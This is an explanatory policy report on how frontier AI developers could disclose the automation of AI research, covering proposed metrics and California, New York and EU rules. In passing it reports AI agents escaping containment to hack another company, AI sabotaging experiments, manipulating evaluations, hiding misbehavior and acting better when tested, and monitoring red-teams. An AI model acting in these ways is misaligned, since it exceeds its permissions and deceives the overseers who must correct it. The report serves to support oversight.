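# Mandatory and voluntary disclosure of AI research automation to governments and the public

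## What is to be disclosed, to whom, and why it matters

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out AI research and development (R&D), from writing code to choosing experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already do this and hold most of the evidence of how far it has gone. Some policy groups want a law requiring these companies to report indicators, which are measurements or records of how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, or how well humans oversee the work. Others would encourage disclosure but leave the decision to the companies. The groups also disagree about whether the information should go to a government agency, an outside auditor or the public.

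### What it means to automate AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves what AI systems can do. The report, which came out of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments used to train models. A small earlier study of AI researchers divided the work more finely into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Both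 lists leave out much of the other work a company needs, such as raising money and buying hardware.

A company can automate any part of this work to any degree. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. In both cases a person still picked the task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 some staff at leading companies were delegating all of their coding to AI. There is less evidence that companies are automating the scientific side of the job, especially deciding which experiments are worth running.

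Toner and colleagues do not try to separate AI that assists a researcher from AI that replaces one, because real workflows mix the two. That is reasonable for a workshop report, but it gives companies a lot of room to choose how they present themselves. "Recursive self-improvement," a popular phrase in the industry, is similarly ambiguous. Some companies use it whenever AI helps improve a model, and others only when AI does so with full autonomy, according to the Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* in the Los Angeles Times. Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years.

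### Why outsiders want to know

Disclosure matters partly because, if automation makes AI progress faster, people outside AI companies will have less time to notice new capabilities and prepare for them, and some defenses cannot be sped up much. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Faster progress could also widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, giving the company an advantage that outsiders could not easily see.

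The other reason for disclosure is oversight. As AI does more of the research, people read less of it and may lose the skill to spot problems. A model with goals its makers did not intend could then tamper with the training of its successor. Chan and colleagues also point to an incident in July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not doing AI research, so the incident is evidence about how well companies contain their internal systems, and only indirectly about research.

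The worry about speed rests on a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once models match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power ("compute") could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. In the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion" would compress years of progress into months or less. Several things could stall the loop. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones (diminishing returns). Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist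 automation and delay everything that depends on them, and some steps take a long time, such as a frontier training run, which can last three months or more.

Economists measure diminishing returns with a quantity called r, the returns to research effort, which compares growth in the automated workforce with the rising difficulty of further progress. If r is below 1, progress slows over time. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r held at those levels after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Both assumptions are highly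 uncertain, and the historical data are limited.

The evidence on compute is mixed. Limited data suggest that software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if researchers need proportionally bigger experiments as frontier training runs grow, but nobody has established whether they do. Chan and colleagues found no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

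Companies could supply some of the missing data. To estimate r better, for example, researchers need to know how a developer divides its R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. But disclosure is unlikely to end the argument. Toner and colleagues found that participants who expected rapid progress and participants who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect rapid progress can blame clumsy software that someone will soon fix, rather than a limit on the model's intelligence. People who expect a plateau can likewise see models taking over more tasks as a sign that the easy tasks are running out, not that progress is accelerating. The participants still agreed that gathering indicators would be highly valuable. Records of human review seem to avoid most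 of this problem, because a government can use them to learn whether people are checking AI's work even if it hasn't decided whether an explosion is coming.

### Why the evidence is inside companies

Frontier developers usually use a new model in their own research before they release it, and they may never release it. This use inside the company is called internal deployment. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from the premise that the evidence on whether automating AI research leads to runaway acceleration or to a stall is in internal deployments, which developers have reasons to keep private. Toner and colleagues think a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems start operating in the world.

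Outsiders have benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, but these are a poor substitute for knowing what happens at work. A benchmark needs tasks with clear instructions and a checkable answer, and a lot of research has neither. It depends on context and on other people, and often nobody can say precisely what would count as success. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or for setting a research program's direction. A realistic one would need something like a company's own code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep that material private, and if they published it, it might end up in the training data of the models being tested.

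Measurements made inside and outside a company can also disagree. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compared two of them. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that progress had sped up with its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August. An outsider with only the public scores had no good way to tell which was more accurate.

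Outsiders otherwise depend on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy and give several reasons. Measuring takes staff time that a company has little incentive to spend. How a developer uses AI in research may be part of its competitive advantage. And a company looking for investors may prefer to release the figures that make it look best. Existing laws on frontier AI provide little of the missing information because they mostly cover safety practices and incidents.

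### The choices every proposal makes

Any plan for disclosure has to settle its legal force, its recipient, the form of the information and the timing.

The lightest arrangement is informal sharing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a developer briefing an agency on a new capability or early test results, on terms that both sides find useful. A public pledge is somewhat more binding, since a company that breaks one risks embarrassment. Both count as voluntary disclosure. Disclosure becomes mandatory when a law requires it and sets a penalty for failing to report or for lying. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records. It could correct an honest mistake without penalty, and would not be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. Congress might not need to create a new power to require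 reporting, since Toner and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act as an existing one that the US government could use to require private reporting.

The natural recipient in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which already has voluntary technical partnerships with companies. Companies could also disclose to an auditor. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and about trends in the pace of progress. METR published its conclusions, including that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human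 knowledge. A company can also publish directly, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with *Research acceleration*. OpenAI said that people need to understand how AI is driving research inside the labs if they are to have a say in it. Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a less detailed version than the government or auditors do.

The same fact can be harmless to disclose in one form and sensitive in another. A developer might share a raw figure, such as the share of its compute that goes to autonomous AI work, or only a written summary. Its data might also be combined with other companies' data in an industry aggregate, so that no single company's number shows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to build systems for confidential reporting and suggests that these could use industry-wide aggregates. The candidates it lists for reporting include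 the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert their overseers.

Internal deployment complicates the timing of disclosure more than any other disclosure choice. Companies have tended to publish safety information when they release a model, but by then the model may have been doing research internally for some time. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Developers could instead report at fixed intervals or after specific events. ARI wants both, following US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and announce important changes as they happen. Under its proposal, frontier developers would report every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material shift in automation.

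Leaving auditors aside, the first two choices give four basic combinations:

| | To government | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | A company briefs CAISI on an internal model under a partnership. | OpenAI publishes an account of how AI speeds up its own research. |
| **Mandatory** | Developers file confidential quarterly reports, as ARI proposes. | Developers publish the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. |

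A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. The California law is therefore an example of mandatory public disclosure, but it does not require companies to publish indicators of automation.

### The three positions

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported the first signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and IFP later put the number above 1,300. According to IFP's summary, the signers claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good way to address them.

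Proposals on disclosure from that summer take three approaches. IFP wants companies to publish information about automation widely but voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates to matters such as risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. ARI wants the law to require companies to report indicators confidentially to the federal government, which would then publish aggregate reports. The third approach comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 was reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). The nonprofit wants to force AI labs to be much more open, and its preferred version would make almost all frontier research visible to the public.

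## The indicators that could be reported

All three positions need a list of things for companies to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* has the most detailed list so far, with 14 proposed metrics. They are meant to track how much of the research AI is doing, how fast AI is improving, and whether people still understand and control the work. To assess control, the paper uses the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI produces more code and experiments to check, and a company that needs fewer researchers will have fewer people to check them. But automation could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs of their work and can help review it.

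The metrics fall into four groups by data source: experiments on models, staff surveys, records of daily work, and facts about a company's spending, staffing and rules. The paper also assesses how feasible and how sensitive each metric is, taking into account trade secrets, reputation and employee privacy.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI R&D evaluations | Scores on research tasks, such as replicating a paper | High | Low |
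| Experimental | 2. Human and AI comparisons | Results of humans alone, AI alone and mixed teams on research tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 4. Misalignment evaluations | A model's tendency and ability to misbehave in research settings | High | Low to moderate |
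| Experimental | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of their AI use and productivity gains | High | Low |
| Survey | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | 8. Researcher time allocation | Share of working time spent on each research activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
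| Operational | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | 10. AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI to undermine real research work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | 11. Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and how widely their output varies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
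| Organizational | 12. Distribution of compute | Compute used for training, experiments, internal AI agents, customers and so on | Moderate to high | High |
| Organizational | 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| Organizational | 14. AI permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

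The ratings suggest a problem with letting companies choose what to publish. The two metrics with low sensitivity, benchmark scores and staff surveys, are easy to collect but show only indirectly how a company works. The two with high sensitivity, AI use in high-stakes decisions and distribution of compute, describe the work itself. Researcher time allocation is the main exception, because it comes from real work but its sensitivity is rated only low to moderate.

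### Experiments and surveys

Companies already publish many benchmark results, so reporting the research evaluations would add little burden. The authors would like more of them to cover safety research, so that outsiders could see whether AI is improving at safety work as quickly as at making models more capable. Comparisons with humans cost more, because a company has to recruit skilled people, but they can show what people still contribute. If mixed teams beat AI working alone, that shows human oversight is still improving the results when the humans mostly review the AI's output, but not when they mostly work in parallel with it.

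Two of the experimental metrics concern misbehavior by models. In oversight red-teaming, a company instructs a model to sabotage work in a sealed-off copy of the company's research environment and counts how often its monitoring detects the attempt. This tests the monitoring but does not show whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. Misalignment evaluations test for that, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave better during tests than in real use.

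Compute efficiency is the indicator on the list that comes closest to measuring the speed of research progress. If reaching a fixed benchmark score takes half as much compute this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. A large and sustained rise could be a sign that automation is speeding up research, but it could also come from human ideas, better data or bigger training runs. Some improvements raise efficiency more at larger scale. In one comparison, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small amount of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. A company could therefore appear to be innovating faster when it is only training bigger models.

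In the staff survey, researchers would estimate how much AI speeds up each kind of task, how many hours it saves them, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Self-reported speed-ups can be badly wrong, but they may still be useful for comparing teams, for example to see whether AI helps the people training new models more than it helps the safety staff.

The survey on high-stakes decisions is more ambitious, covering decisions such as scaling up a training run, dividing compute among teams and deploying a model. For each decision, the people involved would mark whether AI drafted the options or the decision memo, supplied the analysis, flagged a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. They would then rate how crucial AI's contribution was and describe any human oversight of it. A company could attach these questions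 to approvals it already requires, such as the sign-off for a training run.

This survey would cover how researchers choose what is worth doing, the part of research with the least public evidence. It also matters for oversight, because an AI mistake does more harm when the decision is bigger. However, the answers depend on judgment, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also wouldn't show whether the decisions were good. If AI is heavily involved and the decisions are poor, automation may be speeding up research less than the answers suggest. The metric's sensitivity is rated high because the answers would probably reveal a company's strategy and how it makes decisions.

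### Records of daily work

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. Some categories cover research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers. Others cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing their output and debugging their behavior. The company would report the average and median share of time spent in each category and track how these shares change. A shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation, of a kind that benchmarks cannot provide.

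Time spent on review is also a direct measure of oversight, especially when compared with the volume of AI output. If review hours stay flat while the amount of AI-written code doubles, each piece of code gets half as much review time on average. Hours are an imperfect measure, though. A researcher may concentrate harder during a shorter review or solve a problem on a walk, and time can move between activities because the company's priorities changed. Employees may also object to time-tracking software. Reporting hours in broad categories would probably reveal little sensitive information, but a detailed breakdown could expose a company's priorities and weaknesses.

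Oversight retrospectives assess what human review of AI-generated work achieved. A company would take random samples of that work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record whether and how a person reviewed each item. It would later report what share had defects, how serious they were and how long they took to find. This works better for code than for scientific papers, where experts can disagree about what counts as a defect and may find one only long after publication. It could be alarming if defects rose while the decision survey showed AI taking a larger part in major decisions, because the company would be relying more on AI as the quality of its work fell.

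Subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tried to undermine real research work, whether or not it succeeded. Examples include sabotaging an experiment, manipulating evaluation results and hiding misbehavior. For each incident, the company would record what happened and when, which model was doing which task, and how much autonomy it had. It would also record how staff detected the attempt, how much damage it did or could have done, and why it seems to have happened. The cause matters because a model that misread its instructions calls for a different response from one that appears to have pursued its own goal. Telling these cases apart will often be hard, since a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

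A raw count of incidents is difficult to interpret because models may evade detection, and a company with good monitoring will probably report more incidents than one with weak monitoring. Results from oversight red-teaming would help. As an invented example, suppose two companies each report 20 incidents, and their monitoring catches 80 percent and 20 percent of staged attempts. If real attempts were as easy to catch as staged ones, the true numbers would be about 25 and 100. They could be higher, because a model trying to avoid notice may be harder to catch than one following a test script. The paper rates the sensitivity of incident data moderate to high, because the data could damage confidence in a company's products and reveal specific weaknesses.

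### Staff, permissions and compute

A company's personnel department already has most of the data on headcount. A fall in the number of researchers might mean that fewer people can do the same work with AI, and a widening spread in their output might mean that some get much more out of the tools than others. Permission lists also take little work to produce, because a company running AI agents must already decide whether the agents can change production code or start a training run without human approval. However, the lists may not match practice if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

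The distribution of compute is more informative. It shows how much of a company's computing goes to training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers, and internal inference, which means running models inside the company, including as coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than compute for customers, the company is probably giving more work to AI, not just getting bigger. Companies already track compute closely because it is expensive, so most of the extra effort would go into sorting it by use. But the figures reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for pre-training, the main stage of training, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

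Public estimates of AI developers' compute spending do not show how much goes to automated researchers. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of the total and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year at about $5 billion, of which roughly 10 percent went to the final training runs for released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the paper uses documents from their stock market listings and estimates the shares at about 23 and 12 percent, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, and would include any spending on automated researchers.

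Anthropic's 2026 filing to go public has the same gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, at most 27 percent of it on serving paying customers. Training, research and internal use together took at least $5.9 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic does not report how much went to each, so the increase could reflect a lot of new automation or very little.

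### Capital share

The capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending, including staff and other costs) × 100

As AI takes over work from people, this percentage should rise. Companies already keep the necessary accounts for budgeting and tax, and the percentage doesn't directly reveal their techniques or capabilities, so the paper rates it highly feasible and only moderately sensitive. However, the percentage can also rise for other reasons.

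Suppose a hypothetical company spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on research compute, with no other research costs. Its capital share is 6 ÷ 8, or 75 percent. The next year it spends $2.2 billion on staff and $11 billion on compute, raising its capital share to 11 ÷ 13.2, or 83 percent. The change looks modest partly because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, but compute spending per dollar of staff spending has risen from $3 to $5.

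The company may have spent most of the extra money on AI agents that do research, or it may have paid for larger training runs designed by the same people working in the same way. The capital share is identical in both cases. The distribution of compute is not:

| Invented figures | First year | Second year, with more automation | Second year, with larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI agents internally | $1 billion | $5 billion | $1.2 billion |
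| Training and experiments | $5 billion | $6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Capital share | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Internal agents' share of research compute | 17% | 45% | 11% |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends combining the two metrics for this reason. Even together they could miss some automation, because the compute for experiments that AI agents launch themselves would be counted under experiments. Toner and colleagues suggest a finer measure that would help, the ratio of compute for experiments designed mainly by people to compute for those designed mainly by AI. This ratio would also show how much a company's leaders trust AI to choose worthwhile research. Waste or a change in chip prices could also raise the capital share, and the compute breakdown wouldn't necessarily reveal either.

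Real companies already have capital shares near the one in the example. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Compute was 75 percent of this combined spending at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai. The staff figures seem to cover all employees, so compute's share would be higher if only researchers were counted. A capital share of 75 percent is therefore unremarkable by itself, and a regulator would learn more from how the share changes over time.

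### What the CSET workshop added

Toner and colleagues drew up their own list from the workshop. It covers broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. They marked some indicators as especially easy to collect now, some as especially valuable, and a few as both:

| | Marked easy to collect | Not marked easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked especially valuable** | Length of tasks AI can complete; measurements of AI R&D progress; researchers' impressions | Performance on "messy" tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly; size and sophistication of tasks delegated to AI |
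| **Not marked especially valuable** | Benchmarks for engineering and for conducting experiments; gap between internal and released models | Benchmarks for ideas and for research strategy; distribution of R&D spending; hiring patterns; changes in the tasks that make up AI R&D |

The 14 metrics do not include the gap between internal and released models. A company that gets a large research advantage from its best model may keep the model to itself for longer, so a widening gap could mean that automation is becoming more important. If the gap were reported, outsiders could also see how far the products they can test lag behind the systems doing the research. Interpreting the gap would require knowing the reason for a delay, since a company might also hold a model back for more safety testing or because it lacks the compute to serve it to customers.

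The size of delegated tasks is closer to what most people mean by automation. A tally of AI-written code barely distinguishes an AI system that fixes a bug from one that runs a month-long project. Toner and colleagues propose two rough measures: how often a person reviews or steps into the work, and what fraction of improvements would earn the AI system first authorship if it were a human colleague. Neither is easy to count, which may be why they did not mark this indicator as easy.

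Hiring patterns could show what a company expects to automate next. If it lays off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists, its leaders may think AI will soon do the engineering but not the science. But a company can shift work away from its employees before it changes whom it hires or fires, so in a rapid transition this indicator would lag. Headcount could even rise as automation advances, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable when AI does the work around them at low cost. For both reasons, a steady headcount is weak evidence that little has changed.

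Both lists mark asking researchers as easy and worthwhile. They seem to differ on spending, which the workshop report marks as neither easy nor especially valuable. Some of this difference probably comes from how spending is defined. The capital share needs only totals that accountants already have, while the workshop's version would separate spending on AI tools, agents, synthetic data and other categories.

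### Leading and trailing indicators

A leading indicator changes before the development that people want to anticipate, and a trailing (or lagging) indicator changes afterward. Benchmarks can be leading indicators, because a model usually becomes able to do a task before a company reorganizes its work around that ability. Records of spending, hiring and working time are trailing indicators, because they describe automation that has already happened, but they have the advantage of describing real work.

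The leading indicators are weakest for the later stages of automation, where they would be most useful. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks in stages, from engineering to conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. Full automation requires AI to reach the last stage, but there may be little data on the later stages until shortly before it does. Their partial solution is to measure how many months AI takes to move between the earlier stages and use that to estimate when it might reach the later ones. This assumes that the later stages aren't different in kind, which is one of the things the experts disagree about.

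*Measuring AI R&D Automation* acknowledges that many of its metrics lag behind automation, so by the time they look worrying there may be much less time to act. The metrics could also mislead. If AI did everything except set the overall direction of research, and the few people who set it were the bottleneck, nearly every indicator would show heavy automation even though AI was not improving much faster. If AI then learned to set the direction, progress might accelerate sharply while the indicators barely changed.

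*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, calls AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. This is compatible with calling records of automation a trailing measure, because the two descriptions concern different events. A record of how much research AI did last quarter trails the automation itself but may come before the more capable models that result. A government mainly worried about those models can still get warning from such a record, provided it arrives quickly.

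Annual reports would probably be too slow, and Sarma and colleagues want several indicators that observers can follow in near real time. Inside companies, these might include the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code they write, their error rates and the kinds of problems people give them. Companies could keep the data private for now but record it in standard formats, so they could share it if governments later set up a system for that. The report suggests that planners should rethink any assumption of slow progress if AI automates more than half of AI research. It also cautions against treating such thresholds as automatic triggers, because AI has passed many once-remarkable milestones without much change in policy, and people argue about what each one means when it arrives.

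### Who should collect what

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* assigns most of the work to companies. To compare progress in safety and capabilities research, it recommends starting with benchmarks and staff surveys. For oversight, it suggests starting with the decision survey, time allocation and permission lists, then adding subversion incidents, and finally retrospectives on defects, which take the most effort. For the extent of automation, companies could begin with headcount, compute distribution and capital share. The paper lists the decision survey among the most feasible places to start on oversight, which is a little optimistic given that it rates the survey's feasibility only low to moderate. A company would first have to decide which decisions count as high-stakes.

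The paper's candidates for confidential reporting to governments include compute distribution, capital share, the decision survey and subversion incidents. It rates all four at least moderately sensitive, which helps explain the confidentiality. Because there are so few frontier developers, an industry aggregate may not hide much about any one of them. The compute and spending figures would show how much AI is doing, while the decision survey and subversion incidents would show how much responsibility it has and whether it is trying to undermine the work.

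Third parties, such as research nonprofits, could estimate headcount and compute distribution from public sources. Professional networking sites give a rough count of researchers. Epoch AI's work on OpenAI shows that compute distribution can also be estimated, though estimates based on spending cannot track finer details of how companies use compute. The paper also proposes that third parties write the time-tracking software and design the surveys, so that each company doesn't have to create its own.

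## What current laws and pending bills require

No US law in force in December 2026 specifically requires a frontier developer to report any of these indicators. California does require the largest developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. New York will follow in January 2027, the European Union has a similar arrangement, and several bills in Congress would create a federal one. Nearly all of these rules concern catastrophic risks, safety incidents and new releases, so a company can hand much of its research over to AI without being clearly required to tell anyone.

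### State laws and the EU code

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers," those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

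A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful oversight, or escaping control. All covered developers, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model.

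Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as the California Legislature explains in its analysis of the bill. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
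- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

The deception clause overlaps with the metric on AI subversion incidents in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* but leaves out many of the minor and failed attempts that the metric would count.

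SB 53 reaches furthest into a company's research by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists this reporting among the main duties on large developers. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but starting in 2027 the office will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents each year. SB 53 is therefore a form of tiered disclosure, in which companies publish their frameworks but send the summaries only to the state. The law doesn't specify what an assessment has to measure, so a company decides whether to include anything about automation. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

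New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. One amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. The last item would let New York count incidents associated with internal use, but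 not measure how much internal use there is. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and, if they are privately held, their owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

The European Union's rules come from its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties bind every developer that sells such models in the EU. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. They must also report serious disruption of critical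 infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within ten and other serious harm within 15.

The code addresses the automation of AI research more directly than the state laws do. It lists the ability to automate such research among the capabilities developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. This could prompt a company to report benchmark scores on research tasks, but the code does not require figures on how much of the company's own research is done by AI.

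| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
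| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| **What the public sees** | Frameworks and release reports | Frameworks and release reports | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| **Reporting on internal use** | Framework and quarterly risk summary | Framework, risk summary and a line in each incident report | Parts of the framework and model report |

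Two other states have passed related laws. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks, according to *United States* (Tam, 2026), a survey of frontier AI rules by a Baker McKenzie lawyer. A similar bill in Utah would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

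### How far the rules reach inside companies

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how US and EU rules from 2025 treat models that companies use internally. It finds three gaps: unclear scope, assessments tied to a single point in time, and regulators who know much less than the companies do.

In the EU, many duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, so it is uncertain how they apply to a model that a developer uses for research and never sells. California avoids some of this uncertainty because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the development and use of a model as well as its release.

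Timing is a problem everywhere. A report written at release describes the model as it was then, but a company can later give the same model better tools, more compute or permission to launch experiments by itself. Any of these changes could greatly increase the share of research done by AI, and there would be no new model to report on. California's quarterly summary helps because it is due whether or not a company has released a model. But it summarizes the company's own assessment, and the state has no routine way to check it against the underlying records.

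The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has written a guide to internal-use risk reports that is meant to meet requirements in California, New York and the EU. It focuses on two dangers, AI systems misbehaving on their own and insiders misusing them. For each, a company would describe the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Automation figures would fit under opportunity, since a model that runs half the experiments has more chances to sabotage them than one that fixes bugs on request. But the guide is only advice, and a company could satisfy the law with a much less detailed report.

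Employees could fill part of the gap if the law protected them when they spoke up. SB 53 protects those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate if such an employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An ordinary researcher who reported that AI had taken over most of a team's work would probably not be protected, because the job may not be covered and automation by itself is neither a violation nor a specific danger. New York's final RAISE Act left out the whistleblower protections and third-party audits that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations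 (RAISE Act)*.

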